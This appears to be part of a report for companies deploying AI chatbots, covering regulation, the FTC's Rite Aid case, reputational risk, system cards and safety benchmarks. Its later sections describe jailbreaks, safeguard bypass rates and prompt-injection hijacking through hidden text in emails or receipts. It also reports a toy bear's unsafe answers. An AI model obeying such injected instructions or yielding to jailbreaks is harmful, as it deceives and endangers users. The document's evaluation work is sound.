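Other parts of the Act already apply. The law firm Cobalt points out that the postponement did not affect the transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026. A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. An airline that built its own chatbot should assume that this duty applies to it. Providers and deployers must also take measures to help their staff understand AI. The original text required them to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding, but legislators decided this was too burdensome, particularly for small firms.

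On 2 December 2026, a ban took effect on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material. A provider also breaks it by releasing a system without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material from it. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A clothing retailer that builds a virtual fitting room on a rented image model would struggle to demonstrate this without trying to defeat its own safeguards. The Act therefore comes close to requiring a test for this kind of harm, even from a company that sees itself as only a user of someone else's model.

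Under the 2024 text, breaking Article 26 or the transparency rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For banned uses, the limits are €35 million and 7%. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The Act does not list a fine for skipping the fundamental rights assessment under Article 27, so the penalty depends on national law.

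### Colorado's retreat from impact assessments

In May 2024, Colorado passed one of the first broad American state laws on AI. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment caused by an AI system. A deployer would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, renewed every year and after any substantial change to the system. The assessment would have had to include "any metrics" used to evaluate the system's performance. A company that had measured nothing would presumably have had no metrics to report, but its assessment would have shown the gap.

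The start date of Colorado's AI Act moved from February to 30 June 2026, and Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, mentions a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry. Legislators then voted to replace the law, 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains.

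The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

It is not entirely clear which Colorado law applies in December 2026. Morrison Foerster (2026) and ArentFox Schiff both concluded that the 2024 law would never take effect. But the final clauses of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) delay the repeal of the old text until 1 January 2027 as well. On a literal reading, the old duties would have applied from 30 June 2026 until then. Legislators almost certainly did not intend this, since they were hurrying to replace the law before 30 June, but the bill does not explicitly rule it out.

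The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's access to education, work, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential government services. Before using it, a deployer must give people clear notice and tell them how to learn more. A prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision and must not simply defer to the system's output. Deployers must also keep records, which may include version numbers and change logs, for at least three years.

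The new law does not require deployers to test the technology. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The law also exempts chatbots that provide information or answer questions, as long as nobody markets, configures or intends them for decisions of the covered kinds and an acceptable use policy forbids such use. The airline's customer-service chatbot would qualify with a suitable policy, though selling plane tickets is not a covered area anyway. The exemption would no longer apply if the airline used the same chatbot to rank job applicants in Colorado.

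Colorado has replaced a duty to look for problems in advance with a duty to explain and reconsider decisions afterwards. Supporters can fairly argue that annual assessments often become paperwork, while a right to human review helps individual applicants. But the review helps only people who ask for it, and a hiring tool may wrongly reject hundreds of applicants over several months before enough of them complain.

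### The retailer that did not test its vendor's face recognition

In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, used a much older law against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The case is the clearest American example of a company getting into legal trouble for not testing a system it bought. The law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

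From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition software from two outside vendors in hundreds of shops. The software compared customers' faces on camera with a watchlist of tens of thousands of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. If it rated two images as similar enough, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Most watchlist entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

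In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches. One watchlist entry triggered more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

According to the complaint, Rite Aid missed several chances to discover the problem. It never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, although the vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It ran a pilot in a few shops but did not measure the rate of false alerts. It then switched to a second vendor, again without asking for test results, even though that vendor's alerts described a match as only "probable". After the launch, employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts, so the company could not calculate an error rate from live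 use either. An internal presentation supporting the programme's expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

The vendors' disclaimers did not protect Rite Aid, and the FTC cited them in arguing that the company had no evidence of accuracy. The agency also accused Rite Aid of breaking an earlier data security order, partly because the company had carried out many security assessments of its suppliers orally and kept no supporting documents, according to the FTC's announcement.

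Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about face recognition. It said they concerned a pilot that ran in a limited number of shops and had ended more than three years earlier (Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023)). It settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), a settlement that a federal judge approved in February 2024, bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Before the company uses any other automated system that monitors customers through physical traits such as voice or gait, it must assess the risks in writing and test the system, and it must repeat both steps at least once a year.

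The order requires Rite Aid to test the system under conditions that closely reproduce actual use, including the equipment and the part that employees play. The company must measure how often the system is wrong by checking its output against independent evidence, such as a person's identity documents. It must also look for the causes of errors and find out whether error rates differ between demographic groups. It may not use the system without reliable scientific evidence that the output is likely to be accurate. Rite Aid must also record whether each live alert was wrong, and its contracts must oblige vendors to supply any information needed for the risk assessment.

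Most of this would also work well for a chatbot. A deployer could test it with the real company documents, check its answers against the actual refund policy, and trace each error to the model, the search or an outdated page. The order binds only Rite Aid, though, and because the case settled, no court decided whether skipping the tests was unlawful. The FTC also complained of poor photographs, untrained staff and missing oversight, so the case does not establish that failing to test would have been enough by itself.

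Rite Aid's settlement with the FTC included no fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a Supreme Court decision in 2021 had taken away one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. Rite Aid would risk civil penalties if it broke the order, but another company making the same mistake for the first time might also receive only a ban and a long list of duties.

### Bank supervisors and bought models

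For longer than most businesses, American banks have been officially expected to check the models they buy. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, in 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. Under the guidance, the agencies expected banks to validate their models, including those from vendors, by having suitably independent people examine whether each model worked as intended.

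On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which keeps the basic method. For example, a bank that buys a model to estimate how likely borrowers are to default first examines the model's design, assumptions and data. It then compares the model's estimates with actual defaults. If the model gave each of 1,000 past borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 30 should have defaulted, and 90 defaults would suggest a serious fault. The bank keeps making this comparison after launch, because its customers and the economy change.

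Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the guidance recommends limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until then. A vendor may keep its code and data secret, but the bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, with outside help if necessary. If the bank adapts the model to its own business, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes.

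Of the four regimes, this guidance describes most directly how deployers should check a model they have bought. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking.

The guidance also excludes AI agents and generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. According to a footnote, this is because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and banks are left to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. In the accompanying bulletin, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies announced plans to ask the public for information about banks' use of such systems. The exclusion was still in place in October, according to *A Distributional Framework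 for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026).

The agencies have a point in excluding chatbots, because the standard comparison checks a predicted number against what later happens, and a chatbot's advice often has no single correct wording. But Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work in risk modelling at a Spanish bank and an insurer, argue that the principles still apply. They send a model the same request many times and study how its answers vary, which requires no access to the vendor's code. For now, the guidance oddly describes in detail how a bank should check a simple model that predicts defaults, but lets the bank decide how to check a chatbot that talks to millions of customers.

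### Would any of these rules make the deployer of an ordinary chatbot test it?

| Regime | Deployers covered | Needed before first use | Penalty | Applies from | Tests of an ordinary customer-service chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Users of AI for hiring, credit and other listed purposes | Human oversight; for some, a rights assessment; tests if the deployer is also the provider | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under Article 26 | 2 December 2027 for most listed uses | No |
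| Colorado SB 26-189 | Companies using AI in important decisions about people | A notice | Up to $20,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 | No |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Most US businesses, but not banks or airlines | Nothing specific; Rite Aid's order requires tests | Usually an order; fines for breaking it | Already in force | Not expressly, but a failure to test could count against the company |
| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Validation, as a general expectation | None for ignoring the guidance itself | April 2026 | No; generative AI is excluded |

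None of the four expressly requires the deployer of an ordinary customer-service chatbot to test it. The FTC Act comes closest. If a shop never checked its chatbot's answers, and the chatbot misinformed thousands of customers about their right to return goods, the FTC could argue that many small losses add up to a substantial injury. That case would be harder to win than the one against Rite Aid, whose employees searched people and called the police. The FTC has no authority over the airline, but the Department of Transportation has a similar power over unfair practices by airlines.

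The chatbot falls outside the strictest European and Colorado rules for a different reason. Apart from safety components, those rules mainly cover decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. A chatbot that wrongly tells a passenger it is safe to fly a week after surgery has not made that kind of decision, even though its mistake could be more dangerous than an unfair ranking of job applicants. Legislators may have good reason not to require every small business with a chat window to run a testing programme. For now, an airline's main legal reason to test its chatbot is still the risk that a passenger will sue. A few states add some encouragement. In Texas, for example, a company that finds a violation through its own tests can use that as a defence.

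## How much does an unsafe model damage the deployer's reputation?

The damage an unsafe model does to a company's reputation is much harder to put a figure on than the legal cost, which a court states in its judgment. If an airline's chatbot insults passengers, the airline may lose bookings, but bookings also change with fares and the season, and nobody counts the travellers who choose a rival without complaining. Researchers have tried to measure the damage using consumer experiments and share prices. Companies also write about it in their annual reports, but they mostly describe what executives fear could happen.

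### Do customers forgive a company for its software's mistakes?

If an airline gives a passenger the wrong refund rule, the passenger's opinion of the airline might depend on whether an employee or a computer made the mistake. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) tested this in a series of experiments. Some participants read that an algorithm had caused a company's error, and others read that people had. In most of the experiments, participants then rated the company on scales such as bad to good.

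In a preliminary experiment with 403 people recruited online, some participants read about an investment firm that had lost its customers' money. They gave the firm an average rating of 4.55 if an algorithm had made the mistake and 3.63 if a manager had. Others read about the same firm without any error, and rated it 5.55 with algorithms and 5.31 with employees. The mistake therefore seems to have lowered the firm's rating by about 1.0 points when an algorithm made it and 1.7 when a person did. However, the paper reports no significant overall effect of errors, which seems inconsistent with gaps this large between groups of about 100 people and may be a mistake in the analysis.

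People also gave more real money through a company when an algorithm was to blame rather than its managers. In another experiment, 157 participants could give up to 150 cents of their pay to charity through an electronics retailer that had run an offensive advertisement. They gave 21 cents on average if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

Srinivasan and Abi's explanation is that people see less intention and judgement in an algorithm, hold it less responsible, and so think less badly of the company. If that is right, the advantage should shrink when the software seems more human. Four experiments tested this:

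| Error (number of participants) | Software or task | Rating after an algorithm's error | Rating after a person's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment firm loses customers' money (372) | Ordinary algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| | Algorithm named "Charles" | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Twitter shows users offensive posts (310) | Ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| | Algorithm that learns from data | 4.21 | 4.20 |
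| University wrongly rejects Asian American applicants (400) | Assessing test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| | Assessing personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Fashion retailer's stylist picks unsuitable clothes (328) | Stylist chooses alone | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| | Stylist chooses with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

Giving the algorithm a name removed the advantage, as did describing it as one that learns or letting the customer interact with it. When the task was to judge applicants' personalities, people rated the university lower for using an algorithm than for using its own staff.

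The airline's chatbot learned from data, converses with customers and may well have a friendly name. No experiment tested all of these features together, but each one alone removed the leniency, so an airline should expect roughly as much blame for its chatbot's mistake as for an employee's. The experiments also predate ChatGPT. People who now use chatbots every day may be more lenient or less, and it is hard to guess which.

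The differences are moderate. Where an ordinary algorithm had an advantage, it was between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual answers vary, based on the published averages. At a third of a standard deviation, a random participant from the algorithm group would rate the company higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, which means many people would still be angrier about the algorithm.

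### One company's failure can make others look unsafe

A deployer may also suffer from a failure it had no part in. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total. In a typical study, people read that an algorithm or an employee in one US state had miscalculated welfare benefits. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or employee in a different state was to make a miscalculation.

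People generalised more from the algorithm's failure than from a person's. In a nationally representative sample of 300, the average rating was 4.81 for another algorithm and 4.30 for another person. Across the main studies, the difference ranged from about a third to two thirds of a standard deviation. Participants who had read about a failed algorithm also said they were less inclined to apply for benefits in their own state if an algorithm would calculate them.

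In a further study of 299 people, the researchers compared algorithms with brands. Participants rated the likelihood of a second failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. An airline might therefore suffer more from a rival's chatbot scandal than from a rival's ordinary service scandal. However, all of these studies concerned government services. Longoni and colleagues expect the same pattern for customer service chatbots but did not test them.

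The cause seems to be a belief that algorithms are much alike. When participants were told that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that these had little in common, the gap between algorithms and people nearly disappeared. That reassurance is probably true for government agencies with separate systems, but only partly true for two airlines that rent the same model. Their prompts, documents and filters differ, but a weakness in the shared model could affect both, so it is fairly sensible for a customer who has read about the first chatbot to worry about the second.

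Human oversight also removed the effect. People rated a second algorithm's likelihood of error at 5.39 if it decided alone and 4.30 if a person made the final decision, which was no worse than the rating for an unaided person. Srinivasan and Abi found what looks like the opposite. After a carmaker recalled vehicles because of an algorithm's mistake, people rated the company 4.13 if it promised more supervision by managers and 4.71 if it promised more supervision by technology. Both results can be true because the first concerns trust in a different organisation's system and the second concerns opinions of the company that has just failed. But an airline that cares about safety should choose the supervision that works, even if announcing it lowers people's opinion of the airline by about half a point.

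Neither paper asked people how they would divide the blame between the company that used the system and the company that built it, which is the question that matters most to anyone deploying another company's model. An airline passenger who has never heard of the developer can hardly blame it. The airline could name the developer, but this might look evasive, as Air Canada's attempt to disown its chatbot did to the tribunal.

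### What share prices can reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their reaction to a failure may be more telling than a stranger's answers to a questionnaire. An event study measures this reaction by comparing a company's share price after some news with the price that would have been likely without it. The difference on a given day is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

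Researchers estimate α and β from the company's earlier share prices. β measures how strongly the shares usually follow the market, and α is their average return when the market does not move. Suppose the airline's β is 1.2 and its α is zero. If the market falls 1% on the day a chatbot scandal breaks, the shares should fall 1.2%. If they fall 4% instead, the abnormal return is −2.8%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

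*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% for AI failures, which would be a loss of about $2.1 billion for a company worth $10 billion. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days.

The 21% average is not a reliable forecast for an ordinary deployer. The study covered only five American firms, so one very large loss could account for most of the average. Four losses of 5% and one of 85%, for example, would also average 21%. The firms also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without AI incidents. The incidents might have caused these problems, but companies already in trouble might also have more incidents, or investors might react more harshly to bad news about them.

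Small effects on share prices are difficult to detect. If an airline's shares typically move by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, they will typically move by about 3.5% over three days, so nobody could confidently attribute a 1% fall over that period to a chatbot. Averaging over many incidents reduces this noise, but a researcher would need about 50 separate incidents to detect an average fall of 1%. Incidents that happen close together need more care, because the same outside news can move all the shares at once.

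Research on cyberattacks covers far more cases than research on AI. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) collected incidents at listed companies between 2012 and 2022 and studied the companies' share prices over three-day windows. Yet researchers still disagree about whether the average fall is distinguishable from chance after correcting for biases in the usual method. The much thinner evidence on AI probably hasn't settled the question either.

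A failure at one company can also move its competitors' shares, which distorts any estimate of the damage that uses those competitors as a benchmark. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel that raises the share price of its rival AMD. An industry index that includes AMD is then a poor benchmark for Intel. Similarly, suppose a chatbot scandal lowers one airline's shares by 3%. If passengers switch to its rivals and their shares rise 1%, a comparison with those rivals would put the damage at 4%. If investors instead become nervous about every airline's chatbot and the rivals' shares fall 1%, the estimate would be 2%.

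Even a perfect estimate of the fall in a company's share price would include more than reputational damage, because the price also reflects the fines, compensation and repairs that investors expect. If an airline loses $100 million in market value and investors expect $30 million of such costs, at most $70 million is due to reputational damage, including lost customers. Researchers seldom know what investors expected. Many deployers, including public bodies and most small businesses, also have no publicly traded shares to study.

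### What companies write about the risk

American listed companies must describe their most significant risks in an annual report called a 10-K. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) covers companies in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, whose reports were available by 15 August 2025. It found that 72% named AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gives a later figure of 83% for 2025.

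In the 2025 count, 38% of companies mentioned reputation as an AI risk, more than mentioned any other. Only 42 companies, about 8% of the index, linked it to errors, inappropriate replies or breakdowns in consumer-facing AI, and 45 worried about AI projects that disappoint or fit badly into the business. CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025) notes that the count also uses a broad definition of AI that includes robotics and automation. The 38% is therefore a poor measure of how many companies fear an unsafe chatbot.

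It is even weaker evidence of how many have suffered from one. A company can warn about damage that has never happened to it or to anyone else, and it has good reason to, because under American securities law a meaningful warning can help protect it if shareholders later sue. The law firm Jones Walker describes drafting these warnings as inherently defensive and often influenced by what similar companies write. One large company's new paragraph about AI can therefore spread to others without any new failures. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the reports, has not adopted specific rules for disclosing AI risks, according to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026).

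*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), which covers smaller companies as well as large ones, gives reputation much less prominence. It searched more than 30,000 reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. A close reading of 50 companies' AI warnings found an average of two sentences per report about reputation and 11 about legal risks, and vague stock phrases were common in all kinds of company. A quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

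The two counts don't necessarily conflict. The Conference Board counted companies that raised a subject, while Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted sentences. A company can easily add a short, vague remark about reputation to its report. Lawyers also have more to write about legal risk, because they can list specific laws and penalties.

### FoloToy's teddy bear

In November 2025, the American consumer group PIRG published *Trouble in Toyland*, its yearly report on dangerous toys. Its testers had held long conversations with several AI toys, including Kumma, a FoloToy teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Kumma told them where to find knives and matches and how to light a match. As the conversations went on, it also discussed sexual practices in detail. PIRG's evidence came from adult testers, so the scandal did not depend on a child being injured.

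OpenAI soon suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy withdrew the bear, then its other products, and announced a safety audit. Within weeks it was selling toys again, saying it had spent a week on review, testing and stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's suspension of the toymaker threatened any toy that depended on OpenAI's models, whatever parents thought of the toymaker. OpenAI also had its own reputation to protect, since news reports about the bear named it as the model's supplier. An airline's chatbot would likewise stop working at once if the model's developer cut off access after a scandal, even if most passengers had never heard of the problem.

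It is harder to isolate how much of the damage came from the public. FoloToy lost whatever it would have sold during the withdrawal, but the company itself chose to withdraw, under pressure from both the publicity and its supplier. Some parents presumably decided never to buy from it. Only a comparison of sales before and after the withdrawal, preferably alongside those of similar toys, could show how many. A quick return to the shops does not show whether customers were still willing to buy.

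A talking toy is close to the worst case for a deployer's reputation. Parents buy it for a child who cannot judge its answers, and a few lines about knives or sex are easy to quote in a headline. An airline chatbot that misstates a baggage rule is more likely to cause a complaint than a news story.

### How large and lasting is the damage?

The experiments suggest that one serious error can noticeably lower people's opinion of a company, but they measured opinions shortly after participants read about the error. The share price studies cover only days. None of these studies tracked customers for months to see whether they came back, so the evidence doesn't support claims that a single AI failure causes permanent damage.

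Famous cases make the damage look larger than it usually is. If 990 of 1,000 chatbot failures go unnoticed and the other ten become scandals that each cost the company 10% of its sales, the average loss is 0.1%. Someone who learns only about the scandals from the news would put the average at 10%, a hundred times too high. Event studies can have the same problem, because researchers need a date on which the public learned of the incident. Celeny and colleagues took their dates from newswire headlines, which leaves out incidents that no journalist reported.

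Publicity can also understate the damage. A passenger who gets a useless answer may book elsewhere next time without complaining, and thousands of such decisions could cost an airline more than one embarrassing screenshot. The airline is better placed than any outside researcher to measure this loss. It could check its chatbot's old conversations for wrong answers, then compare the share of affected passengers who booked again within a year with the share among similar passengers who got correct answers.

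For most deployers, a single chatbot mistake will most likely do little or no measurable damage to their reputation. The greater risk is a rare failure that is easy to quote, involves children or someone's health, or leads the supplier to withdraw the model. Because such failures are rare, a company can learn very little from its own uneventful record about how much damage one would do.

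## What can a deployer learn from vendor documents and public tests?

An airline that has run one chatbot for a year has seen only a few of the ways its model can fail. The developer and outside testers have seen many more, and they publish some of what they find. In a desk assessment, a deployer studies that material before running its own tests. This takes days rather than months, and it can help the airline rule out an unsuitable model early and decide what to test itself.

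### System cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and test results. The shorter version that comes with a downloadable model is often called a model card. The longest cards cover how often a model invents facts, how well it resists prompt injection, and whether it refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They also cover extreme dangers, such as help with building weapons. An airline should start with invented facts, prompt injection and refusals, because its customers will encounter those.

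Some cards are much less useful to a customer-facing business. *GLM-5.3*, the card for a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, opens with coding. Z.ai reports a 50% improvement over the previous model, GLM-5.2, on its own coding test. It adds that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", and that GLM-5.3 more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. An airline doesn't need a chatbot that can exploit software flaws, but it might worry about connecting one to its booking system.

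More important for the airline, the card states that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all of the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour. Developers also teach models to refuse requests at that stage, so safety results for GLM-5.2 may not hold for GLM-5.3.

A developer also decides what to leave out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main testing body for commercial AI, reports in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai published no results for the model's safeguards against misuse or its resistance to attacks on agents. The model did fairly well when CAISI tested it for attacks on agents, but a deployer with only Z.ai's own figures would not have known that.

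Even accurate figures can overstate a model's ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own private programming questions, which were unlikely to be in the model's training data, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

Competitors sometimes publish safety test results that a developer leaves out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so outsiders can repeat the attacks on it.

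Many cards mention outside testers, who do very different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes some who rerun a developer's own tests and others who attack a model with their own methods. Rerunning tests can expose a scoring error but will not reveal a danger the developer never thought to look for. Developers also choose when to invite outsiders and how much to show them. There are few qualified testers and no common technical standards, so an airline can't easily compare one developer's outside review with another's.

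### What EU law makes developers disclose

An airline that builds its own chatbot for the European market is entitled to more information than the public model card. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that plan to build those models into their own systems enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. The duty has applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when it took effect.

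Annex XII of the EU AI Act sets the minimum contents of this documentation, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the largest input the model accepts, and the technical means of connecting it to other software. The developer must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected that data. The developer may protect its trade secrets, so the description could lack detail.

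The annex does not require the developer to hand over safety test results, so an airline could receive everything on the list and still not know how often the model invents facts. The developer also has no such duty to a company that buys a finished chatbot, so that company has to ask the chatbot's supplier. Developers of free, open-source models with public weights are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

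All developers of general-purpose models, including open-source models, must publish a summary of their training content and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The summary describes broad sources rather than listing every work, so an author could rarely use it to prove that a particular book was used for training.

### Training data and copyright

A model's licence gives the airline permission to use the model, but it does not show that the developer had permission to copy the books, websites and computer code in the training data. Those works have their own terms, and some dataset licences forbid commercial use. Few developers publish a complete list of their training data, so a deployer usually has to rely on a general assurance.

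American courts have not settled whether developers need permission to train models on copyrighted work. The answer depends on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent, based partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the plaintiffs had presented weak evidence of harm to the market for their books. However, he thought that copying books for training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

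ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries and lost its fair use defence. The tool did not generate text the way a chatbot does, so it is unclear whether courts will rule the same way against developers of large language models.

These cases all concerned companies that trained or built an AI system. Authors have little reason to sue an airline over training it took no part in. But they could sue if its chatbot reproduced long passages of their work. The airline would also lose its chatbot if a court ordered the developer to withdraw the model. The airline cannot judge either risk well, because the outcome may depend on how the developer obtained its copies years earlier. Some developers promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, which reduces the customers' potential losses but not the uncertainty.

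### How AILuminate grades a model

Public benchmarks let a deployer compare models from different companies. MLCommons, a consortium whose members include AI developers, runs one of the best-known safety benchmarks, AILuminate. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, hate, privacy and unqualified advice. The imagined user is malicious or vulnerable and has at most moderate technical knowledge.

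MLCommons sends the system a large set of prompts and records the replies. It then uses several language models, trained for the purpose, to classify which replies break the benchmark's written rules. MLCommons compares the share of violations with that of a reference system, which combines the results of the two best-performing small open-weight models. If the reference system broke the rules in 20 of every 1,000 replies, the grades would be as follows.

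| Grade | MLCommons' rule | Violations per 1,000 replies in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 60 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 31 to 60 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 10 to 30 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference | Fewer than 10 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of replies | None |

A grade of Good therefore means that a system is about as safe as the reference. A business with a million conversations a year could still see thousands of violations if its users behaved like the imagined ones. An airline with that many conversations would see far fewer, because most passengers don't behave that way.

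MLCommons lists safety grades for 15 systems tested in English. None is Excellent, four are Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. All of the models date from 2024, so the list is of little use for choosing a model in December 2026, but it still shows how much the setup matters. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B both got a grade of Fair when MLCommons used them through the developer's ordinary API, and Good when a filter checked their output. MLCommons therefore tells readers to use the grade for the configuration they plan to deploy.

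The grading rules only loosely match an airline's concerns. No hazard covers a wrong refund policy, so the mistake that lost Air Canada its case would not count as a violation. Medical advice breaks the rules if it lacks a disclaimer, so a chatbot could tell a passenger that flying a week after surgery is probably fine, add a line about consulting a doctor, and pass. The defamation rules cover only living people, not companies such as the Munich publishers that sued Google.

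MLCommons also sends one prompt at a time, so its test would not have caught the answers that FoloToy's teddy bear gave late in long conversations with testers. The bear ran on GPT-4o, one of the eight systems graded Good. The toymaker could have learned little from that grade about the risks of selling the model in a children's toy. The bear's answers do not prove the grade wrong, because FoloToy added its own instructions and OpenAI may have updated the model between the two tests.

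A second MLCommons benchmark measures how much less safe a model becomes when users try to jailbreak it, which means getting round its safeguards, for example by asking it to play a character who has none. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports tests of 39 text models, first with ordinary prompts and then with the same kind of prompts disguised by jailbreaks. The resilience gap is the fall in safety between the two. If 2% of a model's ordinary replies and 17% of its replies under attack break the rules, the gap is 15 percentage points.

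An airline can't look up that figure for its own candidate models, because MLCommons removed the models' names from this draft version. MLCommons also warns that its automatic scorers make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. The benchmark is more useful as a method to copy than as a source of results. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, also from MLCommons, describes a standard for agents that is still in development.

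### Government tests of open-weight models

CAISI names the models in its published results and does not sell a competing product. Its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 contains several results that a deployer could use, though some are more relevant to a customer-service chatbot than others.

| What CAISI tested | How | Result for GLM-5.2 | Relevance to an airline chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking by hidden text | The strongest of 31 public attacks, placed in emails, calendar entries or documents | No attack succeeded | High if the chatbot reads attachments |
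| Hijacking by tailored attacks | Software that kept searching for a better attack | Held out longer than other open-weight models, less long than closed American ones | High |
| Malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most | Low |
| Building working exploits | 10 tasks with tools, up to 300 steps each | Never refused | Low, unless it has powerful tools |
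| Sensitive biology questions | Questions with and without public jailbreaks | Answered more often than American models | Low |

The hijacking results are the most useful to an airline, because the attacks tested resemble a customer sending a receipt with hidden instructions. The model resisted every public attack, but software that adapted its attacks to the model eventually made progress, so good results against known attacks offer only limited reassurance.

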